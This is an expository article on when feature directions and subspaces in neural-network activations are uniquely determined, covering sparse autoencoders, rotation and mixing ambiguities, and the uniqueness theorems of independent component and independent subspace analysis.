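# Identifiability of feature subspaces in learned representations and what it means for interpretability

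## What does it mean for a feature subspace to be identifiable?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Many of its methods take the numbers a network computes between its input and output, split them into parts, and treat each part as representing a concept, such as the French language, the colour red, or the gender of the person in a biography. Identifiability, a notion from statistics, means that only one such split fits both the data and the method's assumptions, apart from changes that make no difference. Without identifiability, another split fits just as well, and a claim like "these directions encode gender" may depend on which split the software happened to return.

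### Activations, features and subspaces

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers called its activation. A language model's layers each compute one such vector for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The representation is the map from inputs to these vectors. An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, so a large body of text gives a cloud of points, which interpretability methods try to describe.

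The individual entries, or neurons, make poor units of description, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have mostly turned to directions instead. The assumption behind this is the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Each concept has a fixed direction φ in activation space, and an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

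h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The weight αᵢ measures how strongly concept i is present in the input. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and lists counterexamples.

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the network expresses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it for any subspace and require further evidence to show that the subspace means anything. The looser usage suits questions of uniqueness better. Under that usage, a feature is a unit into which some method splits activations, usually a direction, and the concept is the property of the input that people think the feature represents. A method can find the right feature even if people are wrong about which concept it represents.

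Some concepts need more than one direction. A compass heading, for instance, takes two numbers, one for north–south and one for east–west. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions, such as a line or plane through the origin, or the equivalent in more dimensions. A feature subspace is a subspace that researchers think represents one concept or a group of related concepts.

Networks may also represent more features than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature picks up some of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the activation measured along the three directions is t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting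 the negative values to zero recovers the features exactly. If all three are equally active, however, the directions cancel, the activation is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. This method works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) build on that idea. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. It has two steps:

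z = σ(Wh + c)  (encoder)

ĥ = Dz + b  (decoder)

The encoder turns the activation h into a code z, a long list of coefficients. In the basic design the function σ sets negative values to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary, and for the middle layers of a language model the dictionary commonly has four to eight times as many directions as the activation has entries. The decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, to give the reconstruction ĥ. W, c, D and b are all learned. Training minimises

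‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

### One cloud, two pairs of axes

In a network whose activations have only two entries, the activation (3, 1) has coefficients 3 and 1 on the horizontal and vertical axes. If both axes are rotated by 45 degrees, so that they point along (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, the coefficients become about 2.83 and −1.41. The corresponding components are (2, 2) and (1, −1), which still add up to (3, 1). Both pairs of axes also reconstruct every other activation exactly, but someone who attached a concept to each axis would get a different account of what the network represents from each pair.

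The axes need not even be perpendicular. For a dictionary D with code z, and any invertible matrix M,

h = Dz = (DM⁻¹)(Mz)

so a change to the directions and a matching change to the coefficients leave every reconstruction as it was. Shi and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a decoder can read a feature's value from an activation, which they call accessibility, from the claim that a method has recovered the feature's direction, which they call identification. Accurate reconstruction does not establish the latter.

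We have to assume something about the cloud to choose between the two pairs of axes. If most points lie on the horizontal or vertical line, each of those points needs one nonzero coefficient with the original axes and two with the turned axes, so we can choose the original pair by preferring sparse codes. But if the two coordinates are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, the cloud is perfectly round. It then looks the same from every angle, so we can't use the points to choose between the pairs, however many points we collect.

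### Unique up to what?

No method in this area has a unique solution, so every identifiability result specifies which changes to a solution are allowed. An indeterminacy is a change that the assumptions don't rule out. These changes form a mathematical group, which means that any of them can be undone and any two can be combined to give another allowed change.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give a definition that also allows for small errors. Let f and g be the representations that come from any two settings of a model's parameters that minimise its expected loss. The representation is near-identifiable up to a group of maps, with tolerance ε, if for every such pair some map T from the group gives

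‖f − T∘g‖ ≤ ε

Here T∘g means "apply g, then T", and the norm is the largest distance between the two vectors over all inputs, ignoring inputs of probability zero. Two runs therefore agree to within ε after a permitted transformation T is applied to one of them. Exact identifiability is the case ε = 0. Since ε is a distance in activation space, it is meaningful only relative to the spread of the activations.

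The definition assumes unlimited data and training that reaches an exact minimum. Real training uses finite data and may stop short of the minimum, so two runs can learn different subspaces even when the minimum is unique. A difference between runs may mean that the subspace is not identifiable, but finding the cause takes more work.

How much an identifiability result is worth to an interpreter depends on the group. The mildest indeterminacy is order and sign. Nobody can say which feature should be number one, and as Nelson and colleagues point out, nothing settles whether a coordinate for an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left. No interpretation hangs on either choice. (In an SAE whose coefficients cannot be negative, the sign is fixed anyway.)

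The reconstruction does not determine a feature's scale, because doubling a direction and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Rescaling does not affect which inputs the feature is active on, but it can change whether one feature is "twice as active" as another. This causes a problem in an SAE, because training could lower the sparsity penalty by shrinking all the coefficients and lengthening all the directions, without making anything sparser. Designers usually prevent this by fixing every dictionary direction at length one.

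Rotation within a subspace is a more serious ambiguity because it can leave individual axes with no counterpart across runs. With the compass heading, one run may return north–south and east–west axes while another returns northeast–southwest and northwest–southeast. Both runs have found the plane of headings, but an axis named in one has no match in the other. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) defines a subspace as identifiable up to rotation if any other set of perpendicular unit axes that yields the same predictions spans the same subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are one set of axes, then the columns of UR are the other, for some rotation or reflection R. The choice of axes doesn't affect operations on the whole subspace. Deleting the subspace, for example, removes the same part of an activation whichever axes a run returned, because the projection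 matrix is the same for both sets: (UR)(UR)ᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ.

Mixing between subspaces is the severe case, since it breaks up the groups themselves. Suppose the columns of A span the plane of headings, with coefficients a, and B is a direction for speed, with coefficient b. Then for any matrix C of the right shape,

h = Aa + Bb = A(a + Cb) + (B − AC)b

The right-hand side is equally exact, but the speed direction has tilted and the "heading" coefficients now vary with speed. The plane spanned by A has not moved, so an analyst who compared only the planes from two runs would see perfect agreement and miss that the readings had changed. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a related result for single features: the vector that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the vector that reads it out, unless both have length near one.

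### Repeatable and true

Two training runs that agree may both be wrong, and Nelson and colleagues give agreement and correctness separate names. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training gives the same representation, up to the named group. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the sources, the hidden variables that generated the data, again up to the named group. The statistical notion is the textbook one, in which different parameter values must imply different distributions of the data. The structural notion has a separate history in econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one underlying structure could have generated a given set of observations. Writers often use "identifiable" for either without saying which. Barez and colleagues, for example, mean the structural kind when they call an SAE identifiable if training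 recovers the true dictionary and codes up to reordering and rescaling.

Let u(x) be the true sources behind input x. Structural near-identifiability requires every minimiser f to satisfy ‖T∘f − u‖ ≤ ε for some permitted map T. Suppose two training runs reach minimisers f and g, with S∘f and T∘g each within ε of u. Then S∘f and T∘g are within 2ε of each other. If the permitted maps are rotations, which preserve distances, undoing S puts f within 2ε of S⁻¹∘T∘g, a rotated copy of g. So if two such runs differ by more than 2ε even after the best rotation, the method does not identify the true sources to within ε.

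The reverse does not hold, and Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary regression. When data follow a curve, the best-fitting straight line is still unique, even though a line is the wrong model. For y = x² with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, that line is y = x − 1/6. Every analyst who fits a line to enough data will find it, and it predicts negative values near x = 0, although x² is never negative. Repeating the analysis can't reveal the error because every repetition assumes a line.

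SAEs can fail in the same way. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a toy case with two true features, where the second is active only if the first is, and an SAE that can learn only one direction. The loss has a single minimum, at a blend of the two features, so a well-trained SAE will learn the blend from any seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). In a related toy case with room for both features, the SAE learned the true ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a similar error in a toy model with five features, two of which are active on average, when the SAE was allowed an average of only 1.8. The SAE's directions for four of the features then included some of the fifth, with a positive sign where the features were positively correlated and a negative sign where they were negatively correlated. There was no blending when the correlation was zero. Because the error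 follows the correlations in the data so closely, reruns will tend to reproduce it.

Toy models allow this check because their builders know the true sources, but nobody knows them for a trained language model. Researchers can measure directly whether separate runs agree. Concluding from that agreement that the runs found the true sources requires assumptions about how the data arose, and the conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions.

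### The network, the decomposition and the label

When someone says that interpretability results are "not unique", they may mean the trained network, the decomposition of its activations, or the concept label on one part of that decomposition. Uniqueness fails for a different reason in each case.

Different weights can compute exactly the same function. Consider a block of a transformer, the standard design for language models, that adds F(x) = W₂σ(W₁x) to its input x. If Q is any rotation and we replace x by Qx, W₁ by W₁Qᵀ and W₂ by QW₂, the block's result becomes Q(x + F(x)). *QuaRot* (2024) explains that applying this throughout a transformer rotates the activations between blocks but leaves the output unchanged, because the usual normalisation step divides by a vector's length, which rotation preserves. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes an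 exception for LayerNorm, an older normalisation that subtracts the average of the entries and so treats one direction differently, though rewriting the network in an equivalent form removes the problem. Attention, which moves information between tokens, allows a wider range of changes. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that any invertible change to its "value" vectors cancels if the next matrix undoes it. These freedoms matter a great deal when comparing two networks, since there is no reason to expect entries at the same position in their activation vectors to correspond. They don't affect the study of one fixed network, because its features rotate along with its activations.

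Even when the network is fixed, its activations can be split into features in more than one way. SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds disagree on many of their features, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) attributes largely to different choices of axes within shared subspaces. Supervised methods, which look for a concept the researcher has named, have a similar problem. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) looked for the gender subspace of BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. They compared logistic regression, a standard classifier, with LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. The two methods found different subspaces, and gender could be predicted from either one as well as from the full activation. However, almost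 no information about gender remained outside the LEACE subspace, and plenty remained outside the classifier's. BERT evidently stores gender redundantly, so several subspaces fit the description "a subspace that predicts gender". Also requiring that no information about gender remain outside the subspace rules out the classifier's, but doesn't prove that only one candidate is left.

Distinct features can have the same label. SAEs produce too many features to inspect by hand, so a language model usually labels each one with a short description based on the inputs that activate it most (*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, 2026). Of 722 SAE features that experts had annotated by hand, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) counts only 235 different labels, with 101 features labeled "plural nouns". Some of these features are in different layers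 or models, where repetition is expected, but the label still doesn't single out one feature.

Several labels can fit one feature equally well. Joshi and colleagues note that a good description predicts when a feature activates on new text, which is weaker than showing that the feature corresponds to the named concept. They add that such descriptions can score highly even on random structure. They also discuss an SAE variant that learns from pairs of texts and provably recovers, up to order and scale, whatever varies between them. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method recovers the joint change, and either label fits it equally well until someone finds texts in which only one changes.

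## When does statistical independence determine directions, and when only subspaces?

A preference for sparse codes is one way to choose between two pairs of axes. An older way is to assume that the concepts vary independently, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for independent one-dimensional sources, and independence usually determines their directions. But some concepts need several coordinates that depend on each other, as the two coordinates of a compass heading do. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) therefore requires independence only between groups of coordinates, which determines the subspaces but not the axes within them.

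### What the covariance can and cannot settle

Both methods start from the same linear model:

x = As

Here x is the observed vector, such as an activation with d entries, after subtracting its average. The vector s holds d sources, and A is an invertible d × d matrix, the mixing. Column j of A is the direction that source j adds to the activation, so it plays the part of a feature direction. We observe only x and want to recover A and s. (The case of more sources than dimensions needs sparsity and comes later.)

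We can't detect changes to the order or scale of the sources here either. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) lists a third such change, which moves a constant from a source into the average. If we give every source mean zero and variance one, only order and sign remain undetermined of these ambiguities.

Any other indeterminacy depends on two assumptions, one about the mixing and one about the sources. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general theorem about this for methods that extract concepts from neural activations. A change of variables can remain as an indeterminacy only if it is compatible with both assumptions. A linear mixing is compatible with every invertible matrix, so nearly all of the restriction must come from the assumption about the sources.

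Much of that work needs only the covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each entry of x and how each pair of entries varies together. Independent sources are uncorrelated, so with unit variances

Σ = E[xxᵀ] = A E[ssᵀ] Aᵀ = AAᵀ

where E denotes an average over the data. The matrix A has d² unknown entries. Σ is symmetric and supplies only d(d+1)/2 equations, which leaves d(d−1)/2 unknowns. Whitening shows what they are. If we replace x by z = Σ^(−1/2)x, the model becomes z = Qs with Q = Σ^(−1/2)A, and

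QQᵀ = Σ^(−1/2) AAᵀ Σ^(−1/2) = I

so Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. ("Rotation" includes reflections from here on.) A rotation in d dimensions has one free angle for each pair of axes, which gives d(d−1)/2 again. The covariance can't reduce this number any further, because whitened data have the same covariance after every rotation.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the covariance matrix Σ. It finds the direction in which x varies most, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to that one, and so on. These directions are eigenvectors of Σ, and they are unique up to sign exactly when the variances along them all differ. If two of the variances are equal, PCA determines only the plane spanned by the corresponding directions, because any two perpendicular axes in that plane fit the covariance equally well.

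Unequal variances make PCA's directions repeatable, or statistically identifiable, but PCA may still miss the sources. Comon (1994) explained in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* that PCA imposes independence only up to second order, meaning that it only removes correlations, and its directions are therefore always perpendicular. For example, if two unit-variance sources point along (1, 0) and (1, 1), at 0 and 45 degrees, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its eigenvectors lie at about 32 and 122 degrees. Everyone who runs PCA on enough of these data will find those two directions, but neither is the direction of a source. PCA finds the true directions only if they are perpendicular and the sources contribute different variances.

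### Why ICA can tolerate one Gaussian source but not two

To find the remaining rotation, ICA uses the shape of the distribution beyond its variances. A simple measure of shape is excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean zero and variance one is the average of its fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian variable, the kind that follows a bell curve. For two independent unit-variance sources, Forré derives the kurtosis along a direction at angle θ to the first source's axis:

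kurt(θ) = cos⁴θ · kurt(s₁) + sin⁴θ · kurt(s₂)

A source spread uniformly between −√3 and √3 has variance one and an average fourth power of 1.8, so its excess kurtosis is −1.2. At 45 degrees, cos⁴θ and sin⁴θ are both 1/4, and two such sources give −0.6. The values for three pairs of sources are:

| Sources | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two uniform | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
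| First uniform, second Gaussian | −1.2 | −0.87 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Two Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two uniform sources, the kurtosis is furthest from zero on the true axes, so a search over angles finds them. In the mixed pair, the search finds the uniform source's axis, and the Gaussian source must lie along the perpendicular. In the bottom row, the search can't single out any axes, because two independent Gaussians with equal variances form the round cloud from the previous section, and any rotation of them is again a pair of independent Gaussians.

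Comon's theorem generalizes this pattern. As stated in *Identifiability of overcomplete* (2024), for independent, non-constant sources and an invertible mixing, the directions are identifiable up to order and scale if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem from the 1950s. By that theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

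The step from one theorem to the other is short. Suppose whitened data can be written as both z = Qs and z = Q′s′, where s and s′ each consist of independent unit-variance sources. Then s′ = Cs, where C = Q′ᵀQ is a rotation, and each entry of s′ is a weighted sum of the entries of s. Those sums are independent, so a non-Gaussian source can appear in only one of them. Its column in C therefore has a single nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1. If at most one source is Gaussian, at most one column remains, and it has the same form because it is perpendicular to the others. C can therefore only reorder the sources and flip their signs.

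Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, concludes that an analyst who trusts the model need only find sources that are pairwise independent. This is a much weaker requirement than independence of the whole set and far easier to check. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that an even weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, can be enough.

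When several sources are Gaussian, independence still determines the directions of the others. Forré proves a theorem about any two descriptions of the same data as mixtures of independent sources, where neither mixing matrix has parallel columns. If a direction in one description has no parallel direction in the other, its source is Gaussian. So if four of ten sources are Gaussian, the six non-Gaussian directions are determined, and only the axes within the Gaussian part are arbitrary.

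Kurtosis is not a reliable test for this problem, though. Forré gives the example of a source that takes the values −a, 0 and a with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Its excess kurtosis is exactly zero, but it is not Gaussian. Two independent sources of this kind have zero excess kurtosis at every angle, like the Gaussians in the table, but their directions are identifiable by Comon's theorem. When a criterion is flat across angles, a different criterion may still identify the directions.

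Squires and Ravikumar state this result for concept extraction in terms of their two sets. If the mixing is linear and the concepts are independent with unit variance, the concepts are determined only up to rotation. Allowing at most one Gaussian concept reduces this ambiguity to relabelings. Sign flips also remain, because flipping a concept's sign doesn't affect its independence or whether it is Gaussian. ICA would therefore give each concept its own direction if concepts were one-dimensional and independent.

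### Groups that cannot be split further

A heading θ takes two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. Knowing the first leaves at most two possible values for the second, so the coordinates are far from independent, and no other pair of axes in the plane gives independent coordinates. Speed might be independent of heading, but ICA assumes that all the coordinates are independent of each other, and the two for heading are not.

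The natural fix is to let sources have several dimensions and require independence only between them, but this requirement alone is too weak to determine a unique grouping. With three independent one-dimensional sources, we could group the first two or the last two and leave the remaining source separate, and either grouping would satisfy the requirement. Gutch and Theis (2012) point out in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* that we could even put everything in one group, since any vector is trivially independent of an empty remainder.

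Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006), solved this by requiring groups to be as small as possible. He calls Y an independent component of a random vector X if some invertible linear map turns X into a pair (Y, Z) with Y and Z independent. A random vector is irreducible if it has no independent component of lower dimension. An independent subspace analysis of X is then an invertible matrix W for which

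WX = (S₁, …, Sₖ)

where the groups Sᵢ are independent of each other and each is irreducible. Nobody has to choose the sizes of the groups in advance, and the definition applies to any random vector. If X itself is irreducible, the analysis returns X whole.

The heading plane is irreducible because no invertible linear map can make its two coordinates independent. Any such map turns the circle into an ellipse, but the possible points for two independent coordinates fill a grid or a rectangle, since every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of the other.

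Variables can also form an irreducible group by sharing a random scale. *Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (Chen, Hansen and Tong, 2026) uses such groups to model financial volatility. Within a group, one random factor multiplies several shocks, so extreme values tend to occur together. The probability that two parts of the group both exceed a large threshold r falls as r^(−ν), where ν describes how heavy the tails are. If the parts were independent, it would fall as r^(−2ν), and no change of axes removes this difference. The coordinates in such a group can be uncorrelated, so correlations alone would not reveal their dependence.

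### The uniqueness theorem for subspaces

Theis's theorem says which parts of such an analysis are unique. If X has a finite covariance, its decomposition into irreducible independent groups exists and is unique apart from

- the order of groups with the same dimension,
- an invertible linear map within each group, and
- an invertible linear map within the Gaussian part, which combines all the Gaussian components.

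The 2006 paper only sketched the proof. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) called a general proof an open question and also sketched one. Gutch and Theis published the full proof in 2012.

In his sketch, Theis orders the groups by size and shows that when an irreducible component of the data is written in terms of a larger group and a smaller one, the coefficients on the smaller group must be zero. The reason is easier to see with second derivatives, which *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* had used to simplify the proof of Comon's theorem. Suppose whitened data z have two decompositions into irreducible independent groups, none of them Gaussian. Independent groups are uncorrelated, so after whitening the subspaces within each decomposition are perpendicular.

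The characteristic function is the average of exp(iu·z) over the data. Let ψ(u) be its logarithm. For independent groups, the characteristic function is a product with one factor per group, so ψ is a sum with one term per group. Its matrix of second derivatives, H(u), is therefore block diagonal, with one block for each group in the first decomposition. The block for group i, Hᵢ(uᵢ), depends only on uᵢ, the part of u in that group, and equals −I at uᵢ = 0 because the data are white.

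Now take one group from the second decomposition and let P be the projection onto its subspace. This group is independent of everything perpendicular to it, so H(u) has zeros there as well, and P commutes with H(u). In the blocks of the first decomposition this means

Pᵢⱼ Hⱼ(uⱼ) = Hᵢ(uᵢ) Pᵢⱼ

For i ≠ j, setting uⱼ = 0 gives Hᵢ(uᵢ)Pᵢⱼ = −Pᵢⱼ for every uᵢ. If Pᵢⱼ were not zero, group i would contain a direction along which the second derivatives never change. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011), in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction*, prove that such a direction carries a Gaussian variable independent of the rest of the group, and we have excluded such variables. So Pᵢⱼ = 0, and P acts on each of the first groups separately.

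Irreducibility finishes the argument. If P kept part of a first group and removed the rest, the two parts would be independent, and the group would not have been irreducible. The new group must therefore consist of whole groups from the first decomposition. It is irreducible too, so it consists of exactly one. (A complete proof also has to deal with points where the characteristic function is zero and has no logarithm.)

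Because the two decompositions contain the same subspaces, the dimensions of those subspaces are the same in both. Gutch and Theis count this as an advantage over PCA, where the analyst decides how many directions of high variance to keep. If the theorem's conditions hold, the distribution determines whether a concept takes two dimensions or three.

Estimating those dimensions from a sample is harder, because the theorem assumes that we know the distribution exactly. A finite sample almost never shows exact independence, so any procedure needs a threshold for how much dependence to ignore. Theis mixed five groups, with dimensions 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and drew 10,000 samples. His algorithm recovered the subspaces but split one of the two-dimensional groups into two single directions, and the result was sensitive to the threshold he chose.

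### The Gaussian part

Independence does not determine individual directions among multiple Gaussian components. Uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent, so after whitening, any set of perpendicular axes splits the Gaussian part into independent one-dimensional components. Theis and colleagues prove that the split into a Gaussian and a non-Gaussian subspace is still unique exactly when the non-Gaussian subspace has the smallest possible dimension, which means that the Gaussian subspace contains all the Gaussian components.

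Suppose there are three dimensions, with one uniform source and two Gaussian sources. If we look for a one-dimensional non-Gaussian subspace, the only answer is the line of the uniform source. If we look for a two-dimensional one, we have to add a Gaussian direction to that line, and any Gaussian direction will do. An analyst who sets the dimension too high will therefore get different subspaces on different runs, even though they all contain the uniform source.

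A Gaussian variable belongs to the Gaussian part only if it is also independent of everything else. Suppose s₁ is standard Gaussian and s₂ is proportional to s₁² − 1. The two are uncorrelated but dependent, because s₂ is a function of s₁. Their joint values lie on a parabola, and no invertible linear map can turn a parabola into the product set that independent coordinates require. The pair is therefore an irreducible group, even though one of its coordinates is Gaussian.

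In simulations, the separation works well when there are many samples. Theis mixed two Gaussians, one uniform source and a two-dimensional group, using 100,000 samples. His algorithm separated the Gaussian part almost perfectly in 99 of 100 runs. The components it assigned to the Gaussians had a median kurtosis within 0.003 of zero, and the uniform source had a median kurtosis of −1.2, as in the table above.

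### Counting the free rotations

Inside a group of dimension m, the theorem allows any invertible m × m matrix. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz note in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* that once both the data and the sources are white, only rotations remain within each subspace. A group of dimension m then has m(m−1)/2 free angles, one for each pair of axes.

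In four dimensions a rotation has six angles. If the data consist of two independent planes, independence fixes four of them, and the other two turn the axes within each plane. For 768 dimensions, the width of the smaller version of BERT, the number of free angles depends heavily on the size of the groups:

| Irreducible groups in 768 dimensions | Free angles | Share of all 294,528 |
|---|---|---|
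| 768 lines, at most one of them Gaussian | 0 | 0% |
| 384 planes | 384 | 0.13% |
| 12 groups of 64 | 24,192 | 8.2% |
| None (all Gaussian) | 294,528 | 100% |

Each of the twelve groups has 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 free angles. Independence fixes all the remaining 270,336 angles, which would mix one group with another.

The last column of the table is a poor guide to how many axes a method gets right. With 384 planes, 99.87% of the angles are fixed, but the free angle in each plane rotates both of its axes, so two equally valid solutions could agree on every plane and not share a single axis. An agreement score would then be low if it matches directions one by one, but high if it compares subspaces.

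In the skewed groups that Chen and colleagues examine, the asymmetry does not remove this freedom. Let L be the columns of A that belong to one group, and let m be a vector that describes the direction and strength of the skew in the group's own coordinates. If we turn the axes by a rotation R, L becomes LR and m becomes Rᵀm, and the distribution of x is exactly the same. L therefore has as many free angles as it would if the distribution were symmetric.

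The product Lm gives a direction that we can interpret, the one in which the group's asymmetry appears in the observed data. Rotating the axes doesn't change this product, because (LR)(Rᵀm) = Lm. The group's contribution to the covariance, LLᵀ, is also invariant. The individual entries of m are not, because they depend on the choice of axes.

Chen and colleagues then choose axes by convention, requiring a certain square block of A to be symmetric and positive definite. The convention makes the reported numbers unique but adds no information about the sources. In a stability test, software with a built-in rule for orienting axes may return the same axes on every run only because of that rule.

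### A concept on a circle

The axes inside a subspace can be undetermined for two reasons, and a compass heading can illustrate both. Suppose a network represents a heading θ by the point (√2 cos θ, √2 sin θ), with all headings equally common. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one, so the data are already white. If we turn the axes by an angle α, the coordinates become √2 cos(θ − α) and √2 sin(θ − α). The angle θ − α is also spread evenly around the circle, so the distribution of the coordinates stays the same.

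Here, anything we compute from the distribution has the same value for every pair of perpendicular axes, so no criterion can choose between them, even with more data or a better algorithm. Excess kurtosis, for example, is −1.5 in every direction. That is further from the Gaussian value of zero than the uniform source's −1.2, so the difficulty isn't that the data look too Gaussian.

Suppose half of the journeys follow a street grid, heading north, east, south or west equally often, while the other half are spread evenly over all headings as before. The headings still cover the whole circle, so the plane remains irreducible. ISA still cannot determine the axes within it, because ISA uses only independence between groups, which rotating the axes within a group does not change. But the distribution is no longer the same in every direction, so a further criterion can distinguish some axes from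 others.

Different criteria lead to different axes. Maximizing the number of zero coordinates gives the compass axes, because half of the points lie on them and have only one nonzero coordinate. Choosing the directions with kurtosis furthest from zero gives the diagonals, where it is −1.75, compared with −1.25 along the compass axes. Both choices are repeatable, but independence gives no reason to prefer either, so anyone who calls an axis "the network's own" has to defend the criterion that produced it.

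Some criteria also fail to detect special axes in a distribution. Take seven evenly spaced points on a circle, one for each day of the week. Rotating them by ten degrees changes the distribution, but their kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction, the same as for the full circle. So when two runs return different axes for a plane, we can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the plane has no special axes or the method can't detect them.

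### What an interpreter can still use

If the model's assumptions hold, the subspace and the part of each activation that lies in it are determined. Statements such as "this plane carries heading" therefore don't depend on the choice of axes within the plane.

ISA also rules out the change described in the previous section, where a plane of headings could stay in place while its coefficients changed from a to a + Cb and so came to vary with the speed b. Unless C is zero, a + Cb is not independent of b. So if heading and speed are independent in the data, requiring the groups to be independent determines both where a subspace lies and how to read its coordinates without interference from the others.

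Distances within a subspace need more care. An arbitrary invertible map can stretch a circle of headings into a long ellipse, on which north and south are much further apart than east and west. Whitening removes the stretching, and the remaining rotations preserve all distances and angles. If δ is the difference between two activations' components in the subspace, their squared distance after whitening is

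δᵀ(LLᵀ)⁺δ

where L again holds the group's columns and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse within the subspace. This contains only δ and LLᵀ, neither of which depends on the axes. It also has the same value if a second network's activations are an invertible linear transformation of the first's, so it can serve to compare networks with unrelated coordinates. The price is that whitening gives every direction the same variance. We can't then ask whether the network spreads out north–south differences more than east–west ones, although LLᵀ still holds the answer for a single network.

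Rotating the axes within a group can invalidate a claim about a single axis, such as "coordinate 3 of this group represents northward motion". It can also change how many of the group's coordinates are nonzero on a given input. Someone who has inputs labelled with their headings can still find north by fitting a direction in the plane to those labels. In that case the labels determine the axis, and independence determines only the plane.

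## When does the answer depend on the algorithm?

The uniqueness theorem for ISA describes exact solutions for a known distribution. In practice, an algorithm works from a finite sample. It searches for the rotation of the whitened data that optimises a contrast function, which measures how independent or non-Gaussian the components are. The result can therefore depend on the sample, the contrast function, the starting point of the search and the rule for choosing the dimensions.

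### ICA first, grouping afterwards

One of the two main methods for ISA runs an ordinary ICA algorithm, which assumes that every source has one dimension, and then groups the components that remain dependent. That assumption is false for any group with several dimensions, but *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, by Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, proves that the method still works under a condition on entropy.

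The entropy H of a continuous variable measures how spread out its distribution is. Among variables with variance one, the Gaussian has the highest. After whitening, ICA can look for the rotation that minimises the sum of the entropies of the single coordinates, while ISA minimises the sum of the entropies of whole groups. By the separation theorem, we can get the ISA solution by reordering the coordinates of the ICA solution, provided that the coordinates u₁, …, uₘ of each group satisfy

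H(w₁u₁ + … + wₘuₘ) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + wₘ²H(uₘ)

for all weights whose squares sum to one. One suitable set of perpendicular axes in each group is enough, since ISA leaves the axes free.

To see why, let y = Ws be any rotation of the true sources. Each yᵢ is a weighted sum of source coordinates, and the squared weights sum to one. The condition limits what mixing within a group can do to the entropy, and a standard inequality for independent variables does the same for mixing between groups. Together they give H(yᵢ) ≥ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²H(sⱼ). The squares in each column of W also sum to one, so adding up over i gives

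Σᵢ H(yᵢ) ≥ Σⱼ H(sⱼ)

No rotation has a lower total than the sources' own coordinates, so these are a solution of the ICA problem.

Szabó and colleagues list several kinds of group that meet the condition. Spherical groups, whose distribution is the same in every direction, meet it in any number of dimensions, and so do elliptical groups, which are stretched versions of spherical ones. A two-dimensional group also meets it if a 90-degree turn leaves its distribution unchanged, as with evenly spread compass headings, or if its two coordinates are only weakly dependent in a sense defined by Takano.

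The seven points for the days of the week, blurred by a little noise, do not satisfy this condition. If we project them onto an axis through one of the points, the other six fall into three pairs, so the values form four clusters instead of seven and the entropy is low. There are seven such axes, but no two are perpendicular. Any perpendicular pair therefore includes an axis with higher entropy, and the inequality fails along the other low-entropy axes. ICA may still succeed on such data, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

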